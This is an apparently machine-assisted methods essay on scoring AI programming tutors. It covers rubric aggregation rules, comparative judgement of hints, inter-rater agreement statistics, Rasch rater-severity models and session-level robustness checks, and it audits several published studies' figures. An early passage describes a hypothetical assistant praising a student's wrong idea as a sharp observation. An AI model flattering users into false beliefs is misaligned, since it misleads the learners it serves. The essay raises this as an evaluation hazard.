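Bo and colleagues varied the chatbot's agreement with wrong beliefs and deliberately left flattery out, so their experiment doesn't show that warmth does harm, although it is sometimes taken as evidence against friendly assistants. In their illustration, the corrective chatbot also calls the student's idea great before correcting it. The experiment does show why a rater should check what the assistant validated before giving marks for "validating" a student. Suppose a student blames the early return in has_repeats, and the assistant calls this a sharp observation and helps to move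 the return. A rater could give that reply full marks for supportiveness under Wlodarski's wording.

The acknowledgement criterion in the code-reading study handles this better. A message scores 2 if it names something important the student got right, 1 if it gives a vague "Good job", and 0 if it praises something wrong. For most courses, acknowledgement is probably the part of tone worth scoring, along with a simple check that no answer is rude.

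### Five ways to combine scores

In the formulas below, s₁ to s_K are one answer's scores on K criteria.

| Rule | Formula | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean as a percentage of the maximum | 100 × sum of scores ÷ (number of answers × top score) | Steps between levels are equal |
| Weighted sum | w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K | Steps are equal, and strength on one criterion makes up for weakness on another at a fixed rate |
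| Share with the desired label | 100 × answers with that label ÷ answers labelled | All other labels are equally bad |
| All-required rule | An answer passes if s₁ ≥ t₁, s₂ ≥ t₂, … and s_K ≥ t_K; report the share that pass | Every criterion is indispensable at its threshold t |
| Uncombined profile | The K results, side by side | The reader can do the weighing |

Averaging scores assumes that the steps between them are equal, which is easy to overlook. On Wlodarski's accuracy scale, a tutor whose three answers all score 2 has made a small slip in each, but none that would lead a student far astray. A tutor whose answers score 3, 3 and 0 has given two flawless answers and one that misleads, yet both tutors average 66.7%.

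But the numbers 3, 2, 1 and 0 only show the order of the four descriptions. Scores of 10, 9, 4 and 0 would fit the wording just as well, and the first tutor would then win by 90% to 66.7%. With 10, 5, 2 and 0, the second tutor would win by 66.7% to 50%. The rubric gives no basis for choosing among these scales. Means are reasonably safe when one assistant has more answers than the other at or above every level, because it then wins under any scale that keeps the order. When one assistant is steady and the other erratic, the result depends on an untested assumption about how far apart the levels are.

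A weighted sum requires choosing the weights. The code-reading researchers chose equal weights but came to doubt that choice. They would now give guidance the most weight, then concealment on a student's first attempt, then acknowledgement. They expect the weight of concealment to shrink, or even reverse, once a student has failed several times.

Reporting the share of responses with the desired label avoids assuming that the labels are equally spaced, but it doesn't distinguish the middle label from the lowest. A mathematics tutor who locates the mistake "to some extent" gets no more credit than one who misses it.

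The percentage of good answers also depends on which answers are counted. Phung and colleagues built a system in which GPT-4 wrote the hints, and GPT-3.5, playing the student, tried to repair the program with the help of GPT-4's explanation. If the repairs didn't succeed often enough after up to three tries, the system gave no hint. On 25 programs for basic algorithms, it gave 19 hints, and 94.7% of them met all four attributes, slightly more than the 92% for human tutors. Counted against all 25 programs, though, only 72% got a good hint, compared with 82% using the same prompts without the filter. The filter may still be worthwhile, since a bad hint can do more damage than none and a human tutor can take over the rest, but readers need both the percentage for hints given and the percentage for all programs.

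### When every criterion has a veto

Under the all-required rule, an answer that is clear, kind and well judged still fails if it is wrong. That fits how teachers think about a false explanation. Phung and colleagues also automatically mark an incorrect hint as uninformative and as failing to conceal. This doesn't change their verdict, because the hint has already failed. But if someone later added up the four attributes instead, a hint would lose three of its four points for one false statement.

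The rule gets harsher with every criterion. If an assistant passes each criterion 90% of the time, independently, it passes four together 66% of the time and eight together 43%. This is most of the reason why GPT-4.1 looks so different under different formulas. The experts passed it on each of the eight criteria between 65% and 95% of the time, but only 32 of its 100 explanations passed all eight. The same experts also ranked the eight versions of each explanation from best (1) to worst (8), which gives another comparison:

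| Source of the explanation | Average of the eight pass rates | Passed all eight | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 32% | 3.09 |
| The course's original tool | 65% | 3% | 5.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained for the task | 59% | 8% | 6.13 |

GPT-4.1 ranks first in every column. The order of the other two depends on the rule. The original tool beats the small Llama model on the average and in the experts' ranking, but loses under the all-required rule. That gap is only five answers in a hundred and could easily be chance, but a paper that reported only that column would rank the tool last.

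A veto also gives an unreliable criterion as much power as a reliable one. The experts agreed closely on correctness, but they agreed less often than chance would predict on "Socratic", which requires a guiding question or statement. GPT-4.1 failed "Socratic" more than any other criterion, so some of its 68 failures depend on which expert read the answer. An evaluator who uses the all-required rule should keep the list short and include only criteria where a failure would make the answer unfit to send.

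### "Super close!"

One message from the code-reading study shows how far the rules can diverge. The exercise asks for the overall purpose of code that prints two numbers, smaller one first. A student instead described the code line by line, saying what it prints if x is less than y and what it prints otherwise. The student needed to be told to make the description more general.

One teaching assistant wrote "Super close!" and then questioned the student's use of the word "input", asking whether the function really asks the user for any. It doesn't, but that wasn't the main problem. The raters gave the message 5 out of 10: 1 for acknowledging what was right, 0 for identifying the issue, 0 for guidance, 2 for concealing the answer and 2 for conversational language.

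The message is useless, yet it gets 5 points, half the total. Its 2 for concealment means especially little, because an assistant that hasn't noticed the problem can't give away the solution. Another assistant's message about the same student answer also got 5, for nearly opposite reasons. It gave the student good advice, to think at a higher level, but then gave away the answer by stating in brackets that the function always prints the smaller number first.

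Here are both, with three other messages from the study. The weights in the fourth column are invented but follow the researchers' suggested order of importance: guidance 4, concealment 3, acknowledgement 2, identification 1 and conversational language 0.

| Message | Scores (acknowledge, identify, guide, conceal, converse) | Sum | Weighted | No zeros? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credits the student's understanding and asks for an overall summary | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 10 | 100% | Pass |
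| Asks for a higher level, then asks which order the numbers come in | 2, 1, 2, 1, 2 | 8 | 80% | Pass |
| On another exercise, credits the right part and supplies the missing piece | 2, 2, 2, 0, 1 | 7 | 70% | Fail |
| Good advice, then the answer in brackets | 0, 1, 2, 0, 2 | 5 | 45% | Fail |
| "Super close!" | 1, 0, 0, 2, 2 | 5 | 40% | Fail |

Weighting lowers the score for "Super close!" to 40% but doesn't mark the message as unfit to send, whereas the rule in the last column does. The rule also matches the researchers' experience that the step from 0 to 1 was much larger than the step from 1 to 2, and that a 0 on any criterion made a message unacceptable.

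They also write that a total of 8 to 10 was generally acceptable, and the two statements can conflict. Of the 15 ways to score 8 on this rubric, five consist of four 2s and a 0. A total in the middle of the scale is even less informative about the individual scores. Of the 51 ways to score 5, only one, a 1 on every criterion, has no zero.

A sensible procedure for this rubric would be to reject any message with a zero on any criterion and use the sum only to compare the rest. This reserves rejection for real failures and still distinguishes decent messages from excellent ones. The procedure would need to change for later attempts, when a student who is still stuck may need a message that scores 0 for concealment.

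### Checking Wlodarski's percentages

In the text, Wlodarski reports a mean for each criterion and, for some, the share of answers at a particular level. A chart shows the percentage distribution of scores for all five criteria. With 60 answers and a top score of 3, each criterion has a maximum of 180 points, so readers can check whether the figures are consistent. All five means correspond to whole numbers of points, but the shares are less consistent.

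| Criterion | Reported mean | Points out of 180 | What the mean implies | What Wlodarski reports in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.9% | 178 | Two answers one point short, or 3.3% | Two answers, given as 3.3% in one place and 1.1% in another |
| Relevance | 92.2% | 166 | 46 answers with full marks, or 76.7% | 82.5% with full marks, which would be 49.5 answers |
| Pedagogical value | 89.4% | 161 | 42 answers with full marks, or 70% | 77.5% with full marks, which would be 46.5 answers |
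| Cognitive load | 82.78% | 149 | Several distributions are possible | Four very verbose answers, given as 5%; four out of 60 is 6.7% |
| Supportiveness | 37.78% | 68 | Several distributions are possible | No share; the distribution appears only in the chart |

The implied figures for relevance and pedagogical value follow from the low scores he reports. All 60 answers scored at least 2 for relevance, which accounts for 120 points, so the other 46 points must come from 46 answers that scored 3. For pedagogical value, one answer scored 1 and the other 59 scored at least 2, which accounts for 119 points, so the other 42 points must come from 42 answers that scored 3.

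The two figures for accuracy differ because the smaller one, 1.1%, is the share of points lost (2 out of 180), which Wlodarski has put next to the number of answers.

The other shares all fit a sample of 80 answers, of which 82.5% is 66, 77.5% is 62 and 5% is four. But the means don't fit, because no whole number of points out of 240 gives 98.9% or 82.78%. With those shares, a sample of 80 would also give means of 94.2% for relevance and 92.1% for pedagogical value, which differ from the reported ones. Perhaps the shares come from an earlier draft with a larger sample, though that is a guess. Wlodarski describes a replication package that includes the ratings "where permitted", and the individual scores would resolve the discrepancy.

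His main findings hold whichever figures are right: the tutor was accurate and mostly relevant, and it rarely encouraged anyone. The discrepancy matters when someone repeats the study with another model. If that model gets full marks for relevance on 80% of answers, it did better than the tutor if the correct figure is 76.7%, but worse if it is 82.5%.

Such slips are fairly common. Lee Solano and colleagues, for example, give their experts' agreement on clarity as 0.20 in a table and 0.29 in the text. Readers can catch these errors only if a paper reports enough numbers. The most useful numbers are the counts of answers at each level of each criterion, which are also the easiest to print. Wlodarski's rubric has 20 such counts, and readers can calculate every mean and share from them.

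Separate counts for each prompt would also show differences that the overall mean hides. The tutor gave encouragement only in answers to the prompt that mentioned something the student had finished. If the 50 answers to the other prompts all scored 1, the ten answers to this prompt average 1.8, compared with 1.13 for the whole sample.

Under the all-required rule, where an answer must meet every criterion to pass, the overall pass rate can't be calculated from the counts for each criterion alone. GPT-4.1's eight pass rates are compatible with any overall rate from 0% to 65%, depending on whether the failures fall on the same explanations or on different ones. To recompute the overall rate, readers need a file that lists all the scores for each answer, one answer per row. They also need the thresholds and weights, preferably fixed before anyone saw the results, and a note on what happened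 to answers that the system held back or the raters skipped.

### Choosing the better of two hints

Experts can also reach a verdict without scoring anything. In comparative judgement, a judge sees two answers to the same student and picks the better one. An algorithm then turns many of these choices, made by several judges, into a ranking. The judges don't have to agree on what separates a 6 from a 7, and a severe judge and a lenient one can make the same choice. But the method assumes that they roughly agree on the order from best to worst.

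In *Howzat?*, Brown, Weill-Tessier and colleagues (2024) used it to compare hints for students who were stuck on a Java program. They took four pieces of unfinished code from real programming sessions and collected 25 hints for each. Four models, with five prompts each, wrote 20 of the hints, and the researchers, all experienced teachers, wrote the other five. Neither the models nor the researchers received a description of the exercise. Java teachers from around the world then judged the hints without knowing who or what had written them. Each judge saw only one of the four programs, and eight to ten judges completed each program.

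Comparing every pair of 25 hints would take 300 judgements for each program. The platform chose pairs as the judging progressed, with fewer comparisons for hints that were clearly good or bad. The researchers planned for about 250 comparisons, or 31 per judge. The judges had no rubric and only had to imagine a stuck student, aged 16 to 18 and in the first year of programming, and choose the better hint.

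The rankings were fairly consistent. Reliability, which would be 1 if the judges' choices fitted a single order perfectly, was 0.73, 0.76 and 0.76 for three of the programs and 0.60 for the fourth. Researchers usually consider 0.7 sufficient.

GPT-4's hints had the best average rank, followed by those of the human experts, and Mixtral's had the worst. The most successful prompt had the model work out what the student's exercise probably was before writing the hint. But each combination of model and prompt produced only four hints, one per program, so the study is weak evidence of which combination is best.

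The judges gave no reasons for their rankings, so Brown and colleagues looked for them afterwards. They measured each hint's length, reading level and sentiment, labelled its content, and used a statistical model to see which features predicted its rank. Hints of 80 to 160 words ranked four or five places above shorter and longer ones. Hints that the Flesch–Kincaid formula rated as readable by a 13-year-old ranked about five places above harder ones. Hints that suggested a different approach to the problem ranked about two places lower, while those that commented on the student's code beyond the bare fix ranked about two places higher.

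Sentiment made practically no difference, which is another reason not to give tone much weight. Whether a hint told the student exactly what to change also made little difference. That is surprising, because ten of the 35 judges who answered a survey said that hints should make students think for themselves. However, only 24 of the 100 hints gave exact instructions, so an effect would have been hard to detect.

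The judges took about 36 seconds to compare a pair of hints totalling 300 words, less than half the time an average reader would need to read them in full. Brown and colleagues point out that a teacher can fairly reject a hint for being too long without finishing it, and that the judges saw the same hints repeatedly. But some of the hints contained subtle errors, such as code that compares a text string with a single character, which are never equal in Java. A hint's length predicted its rank much better than whether it was partly wrong did. In half a minute, a judge can probably tell that a hint is readable but will not always notice that it is false, so somebody should check accuracy separately.

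A ranking also only compares the hints with each other. The top hint out of 25 could still be a bad one, and the average rank is 13 however good the hints are. The researchers had to ask the judges whether the hints were useful, and the judges generally thought that most of them would be better than no hint.

The platform could also estimate how far apart the hints were, on a scale from 0 for the worst to 100 for the best. Brown and colleagues had planned to use these scores but dropped them because one very poor hint pushed up the scores of all the others for the same program. A mediocre hint for that program would have scored higher than a similar one for another program. They used ranks instead, so the gap between first and second place counts the same as the gap between 24th and 25th.

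## Human raters: training, agreement and severity

Rater severity is a rater's steady tendency to score lower than others do. If a strict rater uses a rubric to score one assistant and a lenient rater uses it to score another, the second assistant has an unfair advantage. Comparative judgement largely avoids this problem. Evaluators who use rubrics can train their raters and measure how well they agree, and some also estimate each rater's severity and correct the scores for it.

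### From the first reading to the final score

The choice of raters depends on the criteria. In *Bringing Pedagogy into Focus* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025), two graduate students in education rated 600 answers that a language model had written to forum questions from 85 university courses, on subjects from criminal law to transportation systems. They were well qualified to judge whether an answer encouraged students to reflect, but an accuracy criterion would have required other raters, because nobody could check the facts in all 85 courses. Of the three researchers who scored the messages in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, one had taught the programming course, one had been a teaching assistant on it, and one had never worked with its students. Disagreements with a rater from outside the course can show where a rubric relies on things that only the course staff know.

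Raters who know that a machine wrote an answer may score it differently, so evaluators often hide the source. The code-reading researchers did this, but a rater could often have guessed the source from the length of a message. The model's messages averaged 61 words, while seven of the nine teaching assistants averaged between about 18 and 37.

Blinding can also be partial. In *ExplainRoute* (Gai, Zhang and Huang, 2026), three teaching assistants from an introductory Java course scored 200 tutor responses, five types for each of 40 student explanations. The researchers call the evaluation blinded, but every response came with a label showing its type. Raters needed the label for only one criterion, whether the response followed its intended strategy. They could have scored the other four criteria before seeing the label.

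Before the real scoring, raters calibrate by scoring the same examples separately, comparing scores and arguing about the differences. Li and colleagues used 20 answers for this, and the code-reading researchers held three rounds of 20 messages each. These meetings are useful because they make the rubric more precise. For example, raters split between 1 and 2 for the accuracy of the "extra bug" reply might agree that an invented bug always limits the score to 1 if it would teach the student something false about the language. They would then add that rule to the rubric and keep the reply as a reference example.

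Raters' agreement on calibration examples is a poor guide to their agreement on new ones. For *EduFair-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of fairness in AI tutors, three annotators refined their rubrics over four workshops by studying their disagreements on 180 tutor turns. Their agreement scores, which ranged from 0.81 to 1.00 (perfect agreement), come from the same 180 turns. They might well agree less on conversations they had never discussed.

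After calibration, raters work alone and can't see each other's scores. Ideally two people score every answer, as in the study by Li and colleagues. When that costs too much, a second rater can score a random part of the sample that is large enough to include some bad answers.

Evaluators need a rule for resolving the disagreements that will remain. Li and colleagues' annotators used a scale from 0 to 2 and differed by two points in 1.8% of cases. A researcher discussed each of these with both annotators, and the majority decided the score. The annotators differed by one point in another 11.2% of cases. They and the researcher divided these cases among themselves for a second review, which determined the final score.

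The code-reading researchers took the median of their three scores, which protects against one odd score but can hide a real split. On acknowledgement, which rewards messages for naming what the student got right, two of the raters gave the same score 74% of the time, differed by one point 5% of the time, and differed by the full two points 21% of the time. When careful raters mostly either agree or disagree completely, they are probably reading the criterion differently. For example, they may disagree about whether "It's clear that you understand this code snippet" acknowledges anything specific. The median then reflects only the reading that two of the three raters shared.

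Raters' scoring can also change as they tire or stop noticing a fault they have seen many times. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on tests of how well people work with AI, warns that severity can drift and needs monitoring. Li and colleagues checked agreement after 80 answers. For teaching assistants who grade students' reports, Wlodarski recommends a 20-minute session on a few reference examples, followed by regular spot checks. The same routine would suit people who score an AI assistant's answers. A more demanding check is to mix some early answers back in and compare the rater's new scores with the old ones.

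If a rater scores all of one assistant's answers in the first week and all of another's in the second, drift in the rater's scoring will look like a difference between the assistants. Shuffling the answers before scoring prevents this.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of answers to which two raters give the same score. It can be misleading because two raters who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time, even if neither reads the answers.

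Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is raw agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater gives each score. For a yes-or-no criterion, Pₑ is the product of the two raters' shares of yes plus the product of their shares of no. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less. Researchers often call values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and those from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, but these labels are only conventions.

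Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements alike, which makes little sense on a scale from 0 to 3. Scores of 3 and 2 are a minor difference of opinion, while scores of 3 and 0 suggest that one rater missed something. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a cost:

weighted kappa = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ oᵢⱼ) ÷ (Σ wᵢⱼ eᵢⱼ)

Here oᵢⱼ is the share of answers to which one rater gave i and the other gave j, eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, and wᵢⱼ is the penalty for that combination. With linear weights, the penalty is the distance between the scores, so the penalty for 3 against 0 is three times that for 3 against 2. With quadratic weights, the penalty is the distance squared, so it is nine times as large. The same ratings can give quite different values of kappa under the two schemes, so a paper that reports weighted kappa should state which weights it uses.

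Cohen's kappa compares two raters who have both scored every answer. Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, 1 minus observed disagreement divided by chance disagreement, but works with any number of raters and with missing scores. It suited *EduFair-Bench*, which had three annotators and let them mark some criteria as not applicable.

An intraclass correlation treats scores as numbers and estimates how much of their variation comes from real differences between answers, rather than from the raters or chance. Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 at their check after 80 answers and 0.78 at the end. Some versions ignore a constant gap, so a rater who always scores one point lower than a colleague still counts as agreeing perfectly. These versions are fine for ranking answers, but not for deciding which ones reach a pass mark.

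### High agreement, low kappa

Suppose two raters judge 100 answers for accuracy and agree on 92 of them. Whether kappa is low or high depends on how many answers they pass:

| | Both pass | Only A passes | Only B passes | Both fail | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all answers pass | 90 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 92% | 88.7% | 0.29 |
| Half the answers pass | 46 | 4 | 4 | 46 | 92% | 50% | 0.84 |

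In the first row, each rater passes 94 answers. Chance agreement is 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06, or 88.7%, so the raters can exceed it by at most 11.3 percentage points. They exceed it by 3.3 points, which gives a kappa of 0.29. In the second row, chance agreement is 50%, and the raters exceed it by 42 of a possible 50 points, which gives a kappa of 0.84.

In 1990, Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described a paradox in which raters agree on most items but kappa is low. In the code-reading study, two raters gave the same score for conversational language to 94% of the messages, but their weighted kappa was only 0.24. For concealment of the answer, they agreed on 80%, with a weighted kappa of 0.72. Kappa was lower for conversational language because nearly every message got full marks, so the few disagreements counted heavily.

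A low kappa can reflect a real problem even when raw agreement is high. In the first row of the table, both raters failed only two of the ten answers that at least one of them failed. If the evaluation is meant to find inaccurate answers, these raters are not doing so reliably, despite agreeing on 92% of answers.

The estimate is also unstable when failures are rare. If each rater changed one pass to a fail to match the other, raw agreement would rise to 94% and kappa would rise from 0.29 to 0.54. Including more bad answers in the double-scored sample would make the estimate more stable, but it would also make the sample unsuitable for estimating the assistant's pass rate.

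*Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) compares kappa with several alternatives and recommends the B-statistic, which stays close to raw agreement when one category dominates. For the first row, the B-statistic is 0.91. This is a fair description of the raters' overall consistency, but like raw agreement, it hides their trouble with failures. Cicchetti and Feinstein's older suggestion to report agreement on passes and failures separately is more useful here. In the first row, when one rater passes an answer, the other also passes it 96% of the time, but when one fails an answer, the other fails it only 33% of the time.

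Kappa can also be higher when raters differ more in severity. Shankar and Bangdiwala show two cases in which two raters agree on 60 of 100 items. In the first, one rater says yes to 70 items and the other to 60, and kappa is 0.13. In the second, they say yes to 30 and 60, and kappa is 0.26. Kappa is higher in the second case because raters whose rates of saying yes differ that much would agree less often by chance. A good kappa therefore doesn't prove that two raters are equally strict. The full table of counts shows both their agreement and their difference in severity, and for a yes-or-no criterion it has only four numbers.

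### What Wlodarski's check shows

The instructor who scored the transcripts had also configured the tutor, so the agreement check was Wlodarski's main protection against generous scoring. Two teaching assistants who had previously taken the course spent 90 minutes calibrating on five transcripts. They then independently scored 15 transcripts, five from each session. Each transcript contains two answers and the rubric has five criteria, so each assistant produced 150 scores to compare with the instructor's.

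Weighted kappa with the instructor was 0.76 for one teaching assistant and 0.78 for the other, which is usually labeled substantial agreement. The teaching assistants gave the same score as the instructor 72% to 74% of the time, and 99.3% of the scores were within one point.

However, each kappa pools all five criteria, and pooling can produce a high value even if the raters agree on nothing within any one criterion. Here are invented scores for four answers on two criteria:

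| Answer | Accuracy, rater A | Accuracy, rater B | Supportiveness, rater A | Supportiveness, rater B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

For accuracy, each rater gives two 3s and two 2s, and they agree on two of the four answers. We would expect that much agreement by chance, so kappa is 0. Kappa is also 0 for supportiveness. But if we pool the eight pairs of scores, quadratic weighted kappa is 0.80, because both raters score accuracy high and supportiveness low. The pooled figure doesn't measure whether they can tell a good answer from a bad one.

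Average scores also differed across Wlodarski's criteria. Supportiveness averaged 1.13 out of 3, while the other four averaged between 2.48 and 2.97. If the instructor and a teaching assistant had used each level as often as those averages suggest, but otherwise scored at random within each criterion, they would still have agreed exactly about 67% of the time, with a pooled quadratic weighted kappa of about 0.69. The real figures are only a little higher. (Wlodarski doesn't say which weights he used, but quadratic weights fit his other agreement figures well.) On this estimate, agreement within the criteria was only about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect.

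This rough calculation assumes that the 30 double-scored answers resembled the full sample of 60 and that the teaching assistants used each level about as often as the instructor did. The real agreement on some criteria may be much better. A separate table of scores for each criterion would show whether it is, though the raters had little room to disagree on accuracy because nearly every answer got full marks.

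The figures also do not show who gave the higher score when raters disagreed, which matters most if the concern is generosity. About 27% of the scores differed, nearly all by one point. If the teaching assistants always gave the lower score, their averages would be about nine percentage points below the instructor's, but if the differences went both ways, the averages could be identical. Wlodarski notes that he had too few overlapping ratings to establish reliability for the full sample.

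In the study by Gai and colleagues, the Java teaching assistants who rated responses for actionability had an average weighted kappa of 0.71 across five types of response. They could see the type labels, so some of that agreement could come from shared expectations about each type, such as that a direct answer leaves the student nothing to do. On the three criteria where nearly every response scored close to 5 out of 5, exact agreement was 78% to 87%, and the researchers reasonably treated kappa as uninformative.

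### Separating a strict rater from a weak answer

A low score can mean that the answer was poor, the criterion was hard to meet, or the rater was strict. The many-facet Rasch model, which Mike Linacre published in 1989, estimates these influences separately. It belongs to a family of models that psychologists developed for exams, where marks depend on both question difficulty and student ability.

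*A Psychometric Framework for Context-Conditional Evaluation of LLM Tutoring in Programming Education* by Shin, Li and colleagues (2026) applies the model to answers from CodeHelp. For a criterion that an answer either meets or doesn't, the equation is:

log-odds of a pass = answer quality − criterion difficulty − rater severity + effects of the query

Log-odds express a probability p as the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). A 50% chance is 0, a 73% chance is 1, and a 27% chance is −1. The scale is convenient because influences can be added and subtracted without giving a probability below 0% or above 100%.

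In the model, an answer of average quality has a value of 0. If a criterion has a difficulty of 1.5, the log-odds that a rater of average severity passes this answer are −1.5, which is an 18% chance. For a stricter rater, with a severity of 0.5, the log-odds fall to −2, or 12%. If the answer's quality were 2, the log-odds for the stricter rater would be 0, and that rater would pass it half the time.

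The model estimates the qualities, difficulties and severities that make the ratings most plausible. It can separate severity from quality only if raters score some of the same answers. If two people score the same answers and one regularly passes fewer, the difference must come from the raters. A lower pass rate on entirely different answers could mean either that the rater was stricter or that the answers were worse. For rubrics with more than two levels, the model adds a threshold for each step up the scale.

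The standard many-facet Rasch model gives each rater a single severity, which applies to every criterion and doesn't change over time. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that existing models assume a rater's severity doesn't depend on the order in which they score. Raters therefore still need to be monitored for drift when the standard model is used.

### Two experts and 249 CodeHelp answers

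Shin and colleagues studied a C++ course with 669 students in spring 2024. Students had to write the functions that copy and delete an object that manages its own memory. The researchers took one question and its answer from each student who used CodeHelp, 249 pairs in all.

Two experts each scored all 249 answers on five criteria: whether the answer identified the student's mistakes, located them, gave relevant guidance, gave accurate guidance, and suggested correct next steps. Before scoring, the experts reviewed worked examples and calibrated on 20 exchanges, and they held another check halfway through. The first four criteria had a "partial" level, which the researchers counted as a fail. The researchers fitted the model to all 2,490 original ratings, whereas Li and colleagues reduced each pair of scores to one.

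The two raters were almost equally severe, with estimated severities of −0.036 and +0.036. For an answer with an even chance of passing, the gap between them changes that chance by less than two percentage points. Their raw pass rates across all the criteria were also close, at 63.9% and 62.7%.

A single overall severity for each rater can hide differences between criteria that cancel out. The slightly more lenient rater passed 15 more answers for locating the mistake and 10 fewer for correct next steps. Two equally severe raters can also disagree about individual answers, for example if each passes half of them but they choose different halves.

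Shin and colleagues describe kappa as low to moderate, without giving the values, and attribute this to the kappa paradox. The paradox could explain low values for accuracy of guidance and next steps, where the raters passed 83% to 89% of answers, but not for the other three criteria, where they passed 39% to 54%. For identifying mistakes, chance agreement was almost exactly 50%, so a kappa of 0.4 would mean the two experts agreed on only about 70% of answers.

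The researchers also estimated how much it helped if the student had supplied enough information. The estimated effect was positive for every criterion, at about four percentage points for the first three and seven or eight for accuracy and next steps. All five estimates are compatible with no effect, because the experts judged only about 5% of the questions to lack information after CodeHelp had rejected the worst ones.

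### Raw pass rates and estimated difficulties

The study's main conclusion is that the tutor has more trouble identifying and locating mistakes than giving correct advice. This conclusion rests on the estimated difficulties, which are inconsistent with the paper's raw pass rates. The last column below shows the approximate pass rate implied by each difficulty, allowing for the spread in answer quality and for nearly all students having supplied enough information.

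| Criterion | Passed by rater 1 | Passed by rater 2 | Estimated difficulty | Pass rate that this difficulty implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies mistakes | 53.0% | 51.0% | 1.52 | about 25% |
| Locates mistakes | 54.2% | 48.2% | 1.55 | about 25% |
| Gives relevant guidance | 40.6% | 39.4% | 0.00 | about 54% |
| Guidance is accurate | 89.2% | 88.0% | −1.58 | about 86% |
| Next steps are correct | 82.7% | 86.7% | −1.49 | about 86% |

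The last two rows match reasonably well, but for the first two criteria the raters passed about twice as many answers as the difficulties imply, and for guidance they passed considerably fewer. The hardest criterion to meet was guidance according to the raw rates but diagnosis according to the model.

Correcting for severity can't explain the mismatch between the raw pass rates and the estimated difficulties, because the two raters were almost equally strict and both scored everything. In a plain Rasch model with no missing ratings, the criterion with the fewest passes is always estimated as the hardest, and the effects of the students' information are far too small to reverse the order. Statistical uncertainty isn't enough either, since even the lowest plausible difficulty for identifying mistakes, 0.82, would imply a pass rate below 40%. Mixed-up labels wouldn't explain the mismatch, because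 no criterion had a raw pass rate near 25%.

Shin and colleagues don't explain the gap. They mention that guidance had the lowest raw pass rate, then present the difficulties as if the two results were consistent. One of the tables or the code may contain an error, or the two analyses may have used different versions of the data, but the published figures don't show which.

The researchers tested the model by comparing how well four versions predict ratings they haven't seen. The best version scored −1,419, where closer to zero is better, but predicting each criterion's raw pass rate for every answer would have scored about −1,420. The comparison therefore identifies the best of the four versions but doesn't show that it describes the ratings well. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies Rasch models to the evaluation of language models, explains that in the Rasch tradition the data must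 fit the model before anyone relies on the measurements. The researchers could easily have checked the fit by generating artificial ratings from the fitted model and comparing their pass rates with the real ones.

Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the raw rates are the safer guide because they are simple counts from two raters who scored every answer. They support the conclusions that CodeHelp's advice was usually accurate and that it fully identified the student's mistakes only about half the time, but not the claim that diagnosis was its weakest point.

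The difference affects which part of the tutor to improve first. Shin and colleagues suggest that the tutor should ask students for error messages and small examples of the failing code, which would help with diagnosis. A teacher going by the raw rates might start with the guidance instead. An answer does not get full credit for guidance if it is generic, includes unrelated information or misses part of the student's question. Longer answers tended to do worse on this criterion.

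## Does the result hold across sessions?

Even if every rater were equally strict, an average over several sessions could still mislead. Sessions differ in their topics and prompts, students know more in later sessions, and the company that runs the model may have changed it between sessions. Suppose an assistant averages 95% in a session on the concept of loops and 65% in a session on debugging. The overall mean of 80% describes neither session. If next year's course has two debugging sessions for every session on concepts, the mean drops to 75%, although the assistant is no worse.

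Wlodarski's course moved from finance to design concepts. The tutor slipped on accuracy twice, both times late in the sequence, in answers about advanced concepts. It offered encouragement only in answers to the last of the six prompts.

### Sampling by session

Wlodarski drew ten conversations from each session, so the three topics have equal weight. A single draw of 30 from all 87 conversations could have favoured one topic by chance. Keeping both prompts of a conversation together preserves the context of the second answer.

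His broad conclusions held within each session and with any one session left out. He doesn't print the session figures, but readers can work out limits on the leave-one-out means from the totals. The 60 answers lost only two of 180 points for accuracy, so any 40 of them lost at most two of 120. They earned 68 points for supportiveness, so any 40 earned at most 68 of 120.

| Criterion | Mean of all three sessions | Limit when one session is left out |
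|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.9% | at least 98.3% |
| Relevance | 92.2% | at least 88.3% |
| Pedagogical value | 89.4% | at least 84.2% |
| Cognitive load | 82.8% | at least 74.2% |
| Supportiveness | 37.8% | at most 56.7% |

Supportiveness would have come last whichever session he omitted, so the leave-one-out check was bound to support his conclusions. The mean for each session would be more informative, because a relevance score of 92.2% could come from three sessions near 92% or from two perfect sessions and one at 77%.

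For supportiveness, suppose again that every answer to the first five prompts scored 1, and that eight of the ten answers to the last prompt scored 2 and the other two scored 1. The session means would be 33%, 33% and 47%, so the tutor would look unsupportive in every session.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, used three language models to judge the safety of other models' answers. Differences involving the judges accounted for 73% of the variance in the overall result, and for 68% to 83% when he left out one judge, depending on which. A range like this takes very little space to report and shows readers how much the finding depends on a single judge.

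### The leave-one-out check, worked through

Take three invented sessions with equal numbers of answers and means of 90%, 85% and 73%. The overall mean is 82.7%.

| Session left out | Mean of the other two |
|---|---|
| First (90%) | 79.0% |
| Second (85%) | 81.5% |
| Third (73%) | 87.5% |

The overall result depends most on the third session. Without it, the assistant looks almost five points better. The jackknife, a statistical method built on omitting one part of the data at a time, turns these three means into a standard error:

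standard error = √[ (k − 1) ÷ k × Σ (mᵢ − m̄)² ]

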